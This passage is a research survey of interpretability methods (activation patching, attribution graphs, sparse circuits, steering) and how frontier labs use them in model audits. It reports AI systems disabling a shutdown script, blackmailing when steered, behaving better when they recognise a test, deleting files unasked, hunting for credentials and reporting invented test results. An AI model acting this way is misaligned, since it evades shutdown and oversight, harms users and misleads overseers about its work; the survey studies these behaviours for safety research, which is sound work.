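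The earlier invented logit differences make the quantity concrete. They were 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one, 1.5 when a clean activation goes into the corrupted run, and 0 when a corrupted activation goes into the clean run. Copying the clean activation in adds 4.5. Copying the corrupted one in removes only 3. The interaction is the difference:

interaction = 3 − 1.5 − 0 + (−3) = −1.5

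The two directions of patching can therefore rank components differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of attention heads on five tasks, using three sizes of GPT-2 and models from the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings:

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 Small | 0.996 |
| John and Mary, names swapped | GPT-2 Small | 0.919 |
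| Gender bias | GPT-2 Small | 0.603 |
| John and Mary, unrelated names | GPT-2 Small | 0.509 |
| John and Mary, unrelated names | GPT-2 Medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Agreement was best when the two prompts were nearly the same. The researchers prove that the interaction shrinks as the clean and corrupted activations get closer, and that it vanishes if the later layers respond linearly.

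Very similar prompts hide some components, though. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined the John and Mary circuit with 1,000 prompt pairs that used unrelated names. Copying one name-copying head's clean activation into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than for any other head. Corrupting the same head in the clean run reduced it by only 0.29, the 12th-largest effect. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. Corrupting them in the clean run mattered, but restoring them alone in the corrupted run did almost nothing, because other heads have to use their output. With swapped names, the two rankings nearly agreed, but both would have missed some of these heads.

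Interactions also distort scores for whole circuits. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, whereas ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

Artificial test models can make methods look more reliable than they are. Of 129 small programs that researchers compiled into transformers to test circuit discovery, 99 showed no interaction.

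### Self-repair as a matter of dose

Self-repair is a familiar case of such dependence. Ahmad and colleagues claim that the compensating components push against the signal even before any ablation. To test this, they gave Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B pairs of statements, one true and one false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the verdict, then changed those neurons by measured amounts, which they call doses.

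A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values for the true and false statements, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron is at 4 for a true statement and 1 for the opposite, false statement. Setting it to zero, the usual way to "remove" a neuron, is a dose of −1.67, which pushes it beyond its value for the false statement. If the two values are 2 and −1, setting it to zero is a dose of only −0.33.

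For a component that switches on after damage, the response should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the responses were close to straight lines:

contribution to the verdict = constant + slope × dose

Of the 68 components that responded reliably, 52 had a negative slope, so they worked against the signal, and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at doses that the researchers had held back, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variation depending on the model. Other smooth curves might fit as well, and the pattern levelled off beyond a dose of −1. In GPT-2 Small's John and Mary circuit, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test followed the same pattern, and all seven worked against the signal. The evidence is good for one-word true-or-false verdicts, but it is unknown whether the finding extends to longer answers.

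### Where an abstraction holds

IIA has a different weakness. Because it is an average, it can hide that a hypothesis is right for some inputs and wrong for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and the startup Goodfire, introduced a way to separate these inputs. The method swaps a variable between every pair of inputs in both directions, links the pairs that behave as predicted, and searches for groups of inputs in which at least 98 percent of pairs are linked.

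Researchers first trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(p and q) or r", then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the final answer early in the model. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, according to whether "p and q" was true. When "p and q" is false, the answer is r, so on those inputs a direction that stores only r looks as though it stores the answer. Repeating the search on "p and q" recovered the rest of the formula.

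The results on ordinary pretrained models were less encouraging. Gemma-2-2B read ten short statements about who did what, then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by position in the list, but only 24 percent of pairs behaved as predicted, and the successes were concentrated among the first three statements and the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, a version of DAS meant to isolate the language spoken in a city had an IIA of 14.3 percent. IIA reached about 98 percent within groups of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, but these swaps are an easy test because the language should not change. Li and colleagues conclude that the learned directions separate a few major languages and do not represent language in general.

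This makes DAS more useful for improving a hypothesis, but Li and colleagues still need a person to choose the task and propose the first version. They have also mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable.

### Does performance explain uptake?

Attribution patching was among the best methods for finding circuits and ran on every model in the benchmark, and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI published work that used it. The benchmark can't have caused the early interest, because it appeared in April 2025, a year after DeepMind's study. The labs also didn't simply choose the most accurate version, since OpenAI's researchers knowingly used the plain formula. The method's low compute requirements fit these facts better than its ranking does.

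Benchmark performance explains the adoption of DAS and SAEs much less well. DAS was the best method for locating known variables, but the clear evidence of its use comes mainly from universities. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built investigations around SAE features, even though these did no better than neurons on the benchmark. DAS needs a hypothesis, which the benchmark supplies but a lab investigating unexpected behaviour often lacks. SAEs can suggest candidates that nobody had proposed, but the benchmark does not measure this ability.

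Benchmark scores also leave out the work of preparing prompts. Methods such as edge attribution patching normally need matched clean and corrupted prompts. *CircuitKIT* says circuit discovery has been largely confined to a few standard tasks because these pairs are hard to construct. A benchmark supplies the pairs, but a lab studying a new behaviour has to write its own or, as OpenAI's researchers did, use a baseline that doesn't need them.

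The experiments also differ greatly from the conditions labs work in. The largest language model in any of them has about 9 billion parameters, and much of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 Small. Most tasks have a single right answer of a word or two, and researchers knew in advance what kind of mechanism to expect. No public comparison tests these methods on a frontier model writing software or working through a long problem, the situations where a lab would most want to know which method to trust.

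## Frontier labs' research papers: which methods they use

Benchmarks compare methods on preset tasks, while a lab's own papers show which methods its researchers choose for their own questions. This section covers six publications from 2025 and 2026, three from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. The sample is small and not random, so it can show that a lab has used a method but not how often. In these papers, researchers at all three labs change activations to test what causes a model's behaviour, but seldom by copying them between two matched prompts.

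### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

An attribution graph traces how features combine to produce one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. Building a graph takes five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates what the MLPs compute. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.
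2. Put the features in place of the MLPs. In the 18-layer model, this replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence.
3. For the prompt under study, add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
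4. Calculate each contribution by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the weight of the connection.
5. Delete the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 4 and connects to a "say DA" feature with a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If a feature for "Analytics" contributes 1.2 and the error term contributes −0.2, the "say DA" feature receives a total of 3.0. The weight is a gradient, so the arithmetic resembles attribution patching, except that it uses a feature's full activation on one prompt, while attribution patching usually uses the change between two prompts. Ameisen and colleagues say the core of the calculation is essentially the same as in a 2024 paper by Jacob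 Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda.

In one of their examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote each word's first letter, and meet at a "say DAG" feature. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by directing attention, which the method takes as given.

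### Testing the graph

The frozen replacement gives the right output, but it may not compute it in the same way as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the graph on the original:

1. Choose a group of similar features, such as those for "Digital".
2. Multiply their activations by −1 and pass the change into the MLP outputs over a range of layers.
3. Hold the attention patterns, and everything else in those MLP outputs, at their values from the undisturbed run.
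4. Run the remaining layers, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

In the invented example, the "Digital" feature's activation goes from 4 to −4, and its contribution goes from 2 to −2. This lowers the total input from 3 to −1, so the "say DA" feature should switch off. In the real experiment, suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" features weakened the "say DA" features. Multiplying an activation by −1 is a stronger intervention than ablation, because these features never have negative activations on real inputs.

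A test on arithmetic gave a more mixed result. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit to that of 9 + 9. Suppressing the final 9 should likewise give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the separation into pathways better than they support a precise account of each one.

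Broader measurements support the same conclusion. Across pairs of features, the influence that the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. One layer after an intervention, the frozen replacement and the original model had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues did not test whether their simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams deliberately leave out necessary but uninteresting parts.

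This procedure differs from activation patching in where the new value comes from. In the John and Mary experiment, the researcher copies an activation from a second prompt. An attribution graph needs only one prompt, and the researcher tests it by scaling a feature's own activation. The graph can therefore include parts that comparing a matched pair of prompts would miss. In the acronym example, features for being inside an acronym also promote "DAG". A patch between two acronym prompts would probably not reveal them, since they would be active in both runs. However, ordinary patching lets attention change in response to the new value, whereas Anthropic's graphs and these tests hold attention fixed and so cannot show why a head attended to a particular word.

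### What Anthropic's team does routinely

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of informal research notes, describes the team's usual work. Researchers decompose activations into features or probe directions, assemble these into attribution graphs, and steer with them to test their effect on the output. The description does not mention copying activations from one prompt to another.

The notes also show why the team still needs interventions after finding features. When the researchers prompted the model for the colour of grass, two active features both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected to later features for hex codes, the six-character colour codes used on web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the second feature changed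 the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

Anthropic then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the feature that would change the output in each of ten groups of similar-looking candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.446 using the standard descriptions of each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw which later features each candidate affects. The sample is small, but both results suggest that a feature's description poorly predicts what intervening on it will do.

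The team both suppresses and injects features. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that someone plans to shut it down and finds evidence it could use to blackmail that person. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Injecting one feature related to desperation made the model blackmail the person, but injecting the other candidate features did not.

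Another Anthropic project replaces the second prompt with an edited description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They tested the descriptions on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the end of that line indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and rebuilt activations from both versions of the text. They then added the difference between the two, at a chosen strength, to the model's activation h:

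h + α‖h‖ × (edited − original) / ‖edited − original‖

Here α sets the steering strength and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd. The result is good evidence that the description captured something that affects the rhyme, but not that every detail was right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain false specifics, so they also checked their case studies with attribution graphs, altered prompts and training data.

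### OpenAI's weight-sparse circuits

OpenAI's interpretability work is more varied. Its latent attribution project used attribution patching and steering to find features behind misbehaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from November 2025, instead describes models designed to be easier to interpret. Leo Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

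The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it:

1. Give every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
2. When a switch is off, mean-ablate the node, using its average over the training data.
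3. Train the switches, but not the model, to keep both the error on the task and the number of nodes low.
4. Keep the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

Averaged across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted text equally well. Learning the switches also produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by gradient attribution. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so its nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

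Gao and colleagues used manual activation patching at a later stage, to test their interpretations of the nodes. They examined the circuits for three tasks by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

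The researchers used mean ablation instead of patching to find the circuits because patching can miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation removes the name too, so the circuit has to include that part. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores but produced circuits that the researchers found unsatisfying.

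Their most convincing test changed the model's input rather than its activations. According to their explanation of another circuit, the model judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did so in both the circuit and the complete model. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake.

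Gao and colleagues also trained "bridges" that translate activations between a sparse model and a dense one. They took the difference between a sparse node's activations on two prompts, translated it, and added it to the dense model at a strength between 0 and 1. This is a translated activation patch at full strength and gentle steering at lower strengths. When they changed the node for quotation mark type, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

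OpenAI is still far from using this work in its products. Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect they will never match frontier models. The researchers suggest building a bridged sparse model for a narrow but important subject, such as deception.

### A replication and its warning

Jacob Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, repeated the main experiments on three language tasks. One of Drori's mentors, Nick Turner, had co-written *Circuit Tracing*. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, and the advantage was weaker on the third. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests indicated that they did not match what the full model was doing.

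Drori's simplest test used a nonsense task. In the original task, the model completes a sentence such as "when Rita went out," with "she", or with "he" for a man's name. Drori changed the correct answers to "when" for women and "is" for men, a pattern no model would have learned from ordinary text. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95 percent accuracy. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the method distinguishes the two tasks to some extent. But finding a small, accurate circuit doesn't prove that the model contained that mechanism before pruning.

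Some nodes also changed roles when Drori removed the rest of the network. One node was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the pruned one. Another indicated the gender of the first person in a sentence only after pruning. An attention head that normally focused on the name spread its attention evenly after pruning.

Such differences can lead to wrong predictions. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Drori pruned using only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second person's gender also gives the right answer. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent. Many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they evidently used the shortcut.

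These results are a serious objection to judging circuits only by size and accuracy. A search that can choose among many nodes may remove important ones whose effects cancel out, and may reuse others for a new purpose. The results are weaker evidence against OpenAI's circuits, because Drori used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, and later acknowledged that mean ablation might have been more faithful. OpenAI's successful prediction about long lists also supports at least one of its explanations. Drori recommends finding a better measure of faithfulness and changing the pruning method to satisfy it. He considers causal scrubbing promising but possibly too strict, while Gao and colleagues write that full confidence will ultimately require some variant of it.

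### Google DeepMind's turn to simpler methods

Google DeepMind has published the clearest example of classic activation patching on a large model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, selects the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question once it has identified the answer's text. Besides patching activations, they measured each component's direct contribution to the logits and inspected attention patterns.

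All three techniques, including activation patching, worked at that scale. The researchers identified a small set of important heads and MLPs, but had more difficulty explaining what they did. Some heads seemed to represent the right answer's place in the list, such as second or third. This explanation worked fairly well for ordinary labels but only partly for random letters.

DeepMind followed this with AtP*, its faster search method, and spent much of 2024 on SAEs. In December 2025, DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up on completely reverse-engineering networks. The team now starts from a safety problem, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, steering, probing, and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer).

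Google DeepMind lists self-repair among the obstacles to full reverse-engineering because it prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions such as patching. Existing techniques also work poorly on large models that write long chains of thought and use tools. The team no longer considers GPT-2 Small a useful setting by default, although researchers developed much of the patching literature on it. A project on such a model now needs an especially convincing link to safety.

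One example of the new approach is an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which in an experiment sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Methods that use a model's internals were resource-intensive, so the researchers began by reading the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation. This was still a causal experiment, but it changed the prompt rather than an activation. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, designing a careful activation patching experiment takes much the same skill as choosing a precise edit to a prompt.

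The team has not stopped intervening on activations. Its main example of success is Anthropic's use of steering in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in a talk on the change, Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stressed that the direction came from a single pair of prompts. This kind of steering is a close relative of patching. A patch adds the difference between two activations to one of the runs that produced them:

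a_corr + (a_clean − a_corr) = a_clean

Steering adds such a difference to other prompts, at any strength. This loses the precise comparison but gives researchers a direction they can reuse. DeepMind also supervised a project that removed unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning, so that the model would not learn to rely on them.

Nanda is more sceptical about SAEs. They were useful for generating explanations that nobody had thought of, but worked less well than steering vectors and probes when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. In a recruitment notice for applied work, Google DeepMind also preferred probes to SAEs and wanted any such technique to beat basic alternatives, such as changing the system prompt.

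A drawback of the policy is that some of the most important discoveries may come from work with no obvious application. The DeepMind team accepts this but argues that such work is already popular enough, though it says its members disagree about how much undirected research to keep. The policy also allows complex methods where a lab has already done the work to set them up. For example, the team suggests that anyone who can easily generate attribution graphs should treat them as a standard tool.

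### Interventions and citations compared

| Publication | Model | Main interventions | Purpose | Earlier work it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing features | Explain single outputs | Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda |
| Anthropic: *Circuits Updates* | Claude models, including Haiku 4.5 | Suppressing and injecting features | Predict which features affect behaviour | Anthropic's circuit tracing |
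| Anthropic: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Steering | Check written descriptions of activations | Anthropic's study of planning in poems |
| OpenAI: Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Fine-tuned OpenAI models | Attribution patching, steering | Find causes of misbehaviour | Nanda; Marks and colleagues; Syed and colleagues |
| OpenAI: *Weight-sparse transformers* | Small models trained on code | Mean ablation, activation patching | Find and explain circuits | Redwood's causal scrubbing; earlier work on pruning |
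| Google DeepMind: *A Pragmatic Vision* | Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others | Prompt changes, steering | Solve safety problems | Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Steering, in the broad sense of raising or lowering a chosen direction, is the only intervention on activations that all three labs in this sample use. None of the six publications uses DAS or causal scrubbing as a main method.

For patching, OpenAI's weight-sparse paper cites the safety community's later work, including Heimersheim and Nanda's guide to activation patching, Redwood's causal scrubbing and indirect object papers, ACDC, and AtP*. It does not cite the 2020 papers by Vig's and Geiger's groups or Meng and colleagues' work on causal tracing, though the researchers may well have known them.

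Researchers at the labs also had a good deal of direct contact. Gao and colleagues thank Nanda and several Anthropic researchers for feedback. Dan Mossing, who worked on both OpenAI papers, also co-wrote Anthropic's 2026 paper on natural language autoencoders. Similar methods therefore do not necessarily mean that each lab reached the same conclusion independently.

### What the papers leave out

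The absence of DAS from this sample is only weak evidence that nobody at these labs uses it. Labs choose what to publish, and a paper usually needs something new to report. A researcher who uses activation patching to settle a small question in an afternoon has little reason to write it up. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* mentions its manual patching only briefly, although the researchers relied on it to check their descriptions.

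The labs' own statements support this caution. Anthropic published some of its May 2026 notes because the team would probably never write papers about them, and it asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind told applicants for its applied team to expect to spend about half their time implementing existing methods. Part of the job was helping other teams build probes that monitor deployed models for misuse. This work could matter a great deal to the company without producing a research paper.

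Publications can also make a method look more important to a lab than it is. For example, Anthropic's statement about routine work describes one interpretability team, not everyone who evaluates Claude.

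## Audits of models before release: which methods they use

For each new model, a frontier lab usually publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. The lab runs the tests in it while deciding whether and how to release the model, so system cards are better evidence of standard practice than research papers are.

Three of Anthropic's system cards from 2026 describe how the company examined its models' internals. In two of these audits, researchers steered the model to test what caused its behaviour, while in the third they only read its activations. None of the three cards describes using activation patching between matched prompts, DAS or causal scrubbing. OpenAI or Google DeepMind may audit their models differently.

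### Reading activations and changing them

One method Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 was the activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe an activation in words (*System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026). By April, Anthropic had renamed its version the activation verbaliser because, unlike the original technique, it is trained without supervision (*System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026). The descriptions can contain invented details, so Anthropic trusts a concept more when it recurs at several tokens.

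Researchers also used emotion vectors and persona vectors to audit Mythos Preview. They derive emotion vectors from activations on stories about characters who feel a given emotion, and persona vectors by prompting models to adopt different personalities.

| Method | Model | What researchers do | Do they change activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Both | See which features are active in a transcript | No |
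| Activation oracle or verbaliser | Both | Turn an activation into a description | No |
| Attribution graph | Opus 4.6 | Trace which features contributed to an output | Only if they test the graph afterwards |
| Gradient attribution | Mythos Preview | Estimate which SAE features affect the output | No |
| Emotion and persona vectors | Mythos Preview | Measure the strength of an emotion or trait in the activations | Only if they steer with the vector |
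| Steering | Both | Add or subtract a vector while the model runs | Yes |

Gradient attribution is closely related to attribution patching, and it is the method on either list closest to the patching literature. Anthropic mentions it in one sentence, as a way to identify causally important features in some cases.

### A tool that returned the wrong answer

An investigation of Opus 4.6 shows how a reading of SAE features can mislead. In an automated test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was lying.

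An attribution graph suggested a cause other than deception. The model had computed an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, attention to that earlier result outweighed attention to the tool's output. The deception features did activate after the model had written 491, and the activation oracle described the next token as part of a deceptive response. Anthropic concluded that the model had not inserted the number in order to deceive, but then represented what it had done as misleading.

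The explanation is plausible, but the researchers do not report suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model would then write 492. A second case has better support from outside the graph. During training, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that an answer was 24 and then repeatedly wrote 48. Using the graph, the researchers traced this to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. An error in the training data rewarded the answer 48, as one would expect if the model had memorised it.

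### Suppressing the recognition of a test

The best example of an intervention concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in the output of an early version of Opus 4.6 that it declined to give a formal assessment.

To find out whether the recognition affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers had to change it:

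1. They wrote pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt describes the assistant as an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second describes it as an AI having a conversation with a user.
2. They recorded the activations on both prompts at every layer and took the difference.
3. They subtracted this vector while the model went through the usual audits, at a strength of 0.1. In the middle layer, a strength of 1 corresponds to the length of an average activation. Much more than 0.1 produced garbled or otherwise strange output.
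4. They repeated the experiment with control vectors from pairs that had nothing to do with testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

In Opus 4.6, one of the four vectors the researchers tried had a clear effect. The model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with misuse and with harmful system prompt instructions. With this steering, it behaved worse than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but still better than Sonnet 4.5. The control vectors had substantially smaller effects, so the change did not come merely from disturbing the model. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever vector the researchers subtracted.

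Anthropic repeated the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview with three new vectors. Misbehaviour again rose moderately but stayed below the rates for unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

These results are good evidence that representations of being tested help to restrain the models in some audits. Their implications for real use are less certain. Anthropic points out that wondering about a test may be part of how the model spots a suspicious request, in which case it would also happen with real users. Steering also suppressed awareness of testing only partly. In the blackmail test, researchers applied the activation oracle to 50 tokens sampled from each response and found that steering lowered the share of responses with signs of unspoken awareness, but the share stayed fairly high. The low blackmail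 rate therefore does not show how the model would behave if it had no suspicion of a test.

### Emotions and destructive commands

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete. Anthropic took transcripts from its own staff's use, cut each off just before the destructive step, and had the model continue from there many times, with and without steering.

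Vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and cautious or perfectionist personalities had the opposite effect. The researchers, who had not quite expected the result for emotions, suggest that positive emotion pushes the model to act at once, while negative emotion makes it stop and think. In unsteered sessions, the positive vectors were also more active before destructive steps than before comparable steps where the model paused to think.

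In another experiment, a model searched the memory of a running program for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Steering the feature in either direction reduced the searching. When the researchers suppressed it, the model never considered looking in memory and attempted the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. Reading the active features without steering them would probably have led to the wrong conclusion, that this feature was driving the search. In some other sessions, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. The direction of a feature's effect can therefore depend on how active the feature is, which its label does not show.

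Decisions that depended on any of these experiments are harder to find. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking abilities, and it judged that none of the misbehaviour in Opus 4.6 was serious enough to affect deployment. The clearest practical consequence came from a reading method. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored SAE features for concepts such as deception and cheating. It flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1 percent of a reference set, had Claude group them, and reviewed the most worrying groups by hand. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems it found this way in the training process.

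### The later cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports no steering, patching or ablation in its section on model internals. A Claude-based investigator went through transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. The investigator used descriptions from a natural language autoencoder to look for places where the activations did not match what the model wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

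Some findings are useful without an intervention. In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version had won decisively in its test runs. The model could not run code, and the descriptions of its activations referred to an invented experiment. The finding is only that the activations represented the results as made up, and the transcript confirms that the results were made up.

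Other findings depend on an untested causal assumption. In one group of transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested it had already decided. If so, the written reasoning did not affect the outcome. Researchers could check this by editing the reasoning or changing the activations that seem to hold the decision, but Anthropic reports neither test.

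A successor, Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an outside critique of the system card, notes that 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts received a high score for evaluation awareness, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. A high score means that a judge model, working from the investigator's readings, linked the awareness to a specific choice the audited model made. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The objection is reasonable, because a judge's opinion that a representation shaped a choice does not measure its effect, and the steering experiments on the earlier models had at least attempted to do so.

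### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

In August 2026, researchers connected with Anthropic measured how much such readings reveal about causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works in four steps:

1. Collect 30 responses from a model to each of a set of prompts.
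2. Have an investigator model pick out unexpected behaviours.
3. For each behaviour, have an investigator agent run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have an independent judge score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one example, Gemma made a coding mistake in a function that involved random numbers. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's parameters had misled it, so renaming them should prevent the mistake. If the mistake appeared in 24 of 30 responses before the change and 3 of 30 after it (invented numbers), the prediction would have been right. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured results of the edits and do not treat the explanations as true, because a language model wrote them.

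The researchers used these results to test interpretability tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations (an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE). None of them did better than a predictor that had only the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after the researchers tried to get the predictors to use the tools better. The finding is more credible because two of the four researchers had helped to develop natural language autoencoders, one of the tools that did not help.

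The tools helped in some cases. For the random-number mistake, the autoencoder described the model as probably generating a number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed the predictor to the parameter names. In other cases the output missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled the gains. The descriptions usually mentioned the suspected cause and the behaviour, both of which were already in the transcript, but almost never linked them as cause and effect.

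Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the result may not carry over to audits. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Auditors study behaviours such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more distinctly. Auditors can also concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising. They often want to know what the model believed, which can matter even if the belief had no effect.

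The researchers acknowledge that the last reason is weaker than it looks. An auditor may report that a model thought it was legitimate to work around a permission. This is reassuring only if the model would have left the permission alone if it had thought otherwise, which is a causal claim. The researchers recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as merely suggestive, and ideally testing them by changing the prompt or the activations. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools' findings with what someone could learn from the transcript alone, so it is generally unclear how much the tools added.

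### Why exact patching is rare in these audits

Anthropic does not explain why its auditors use steering but not activation patching. The closest to a documented reason comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who write that designing a counterfactual that isolates the suspected cause is often difficult. The other explanations below are inferences from how the methods work.

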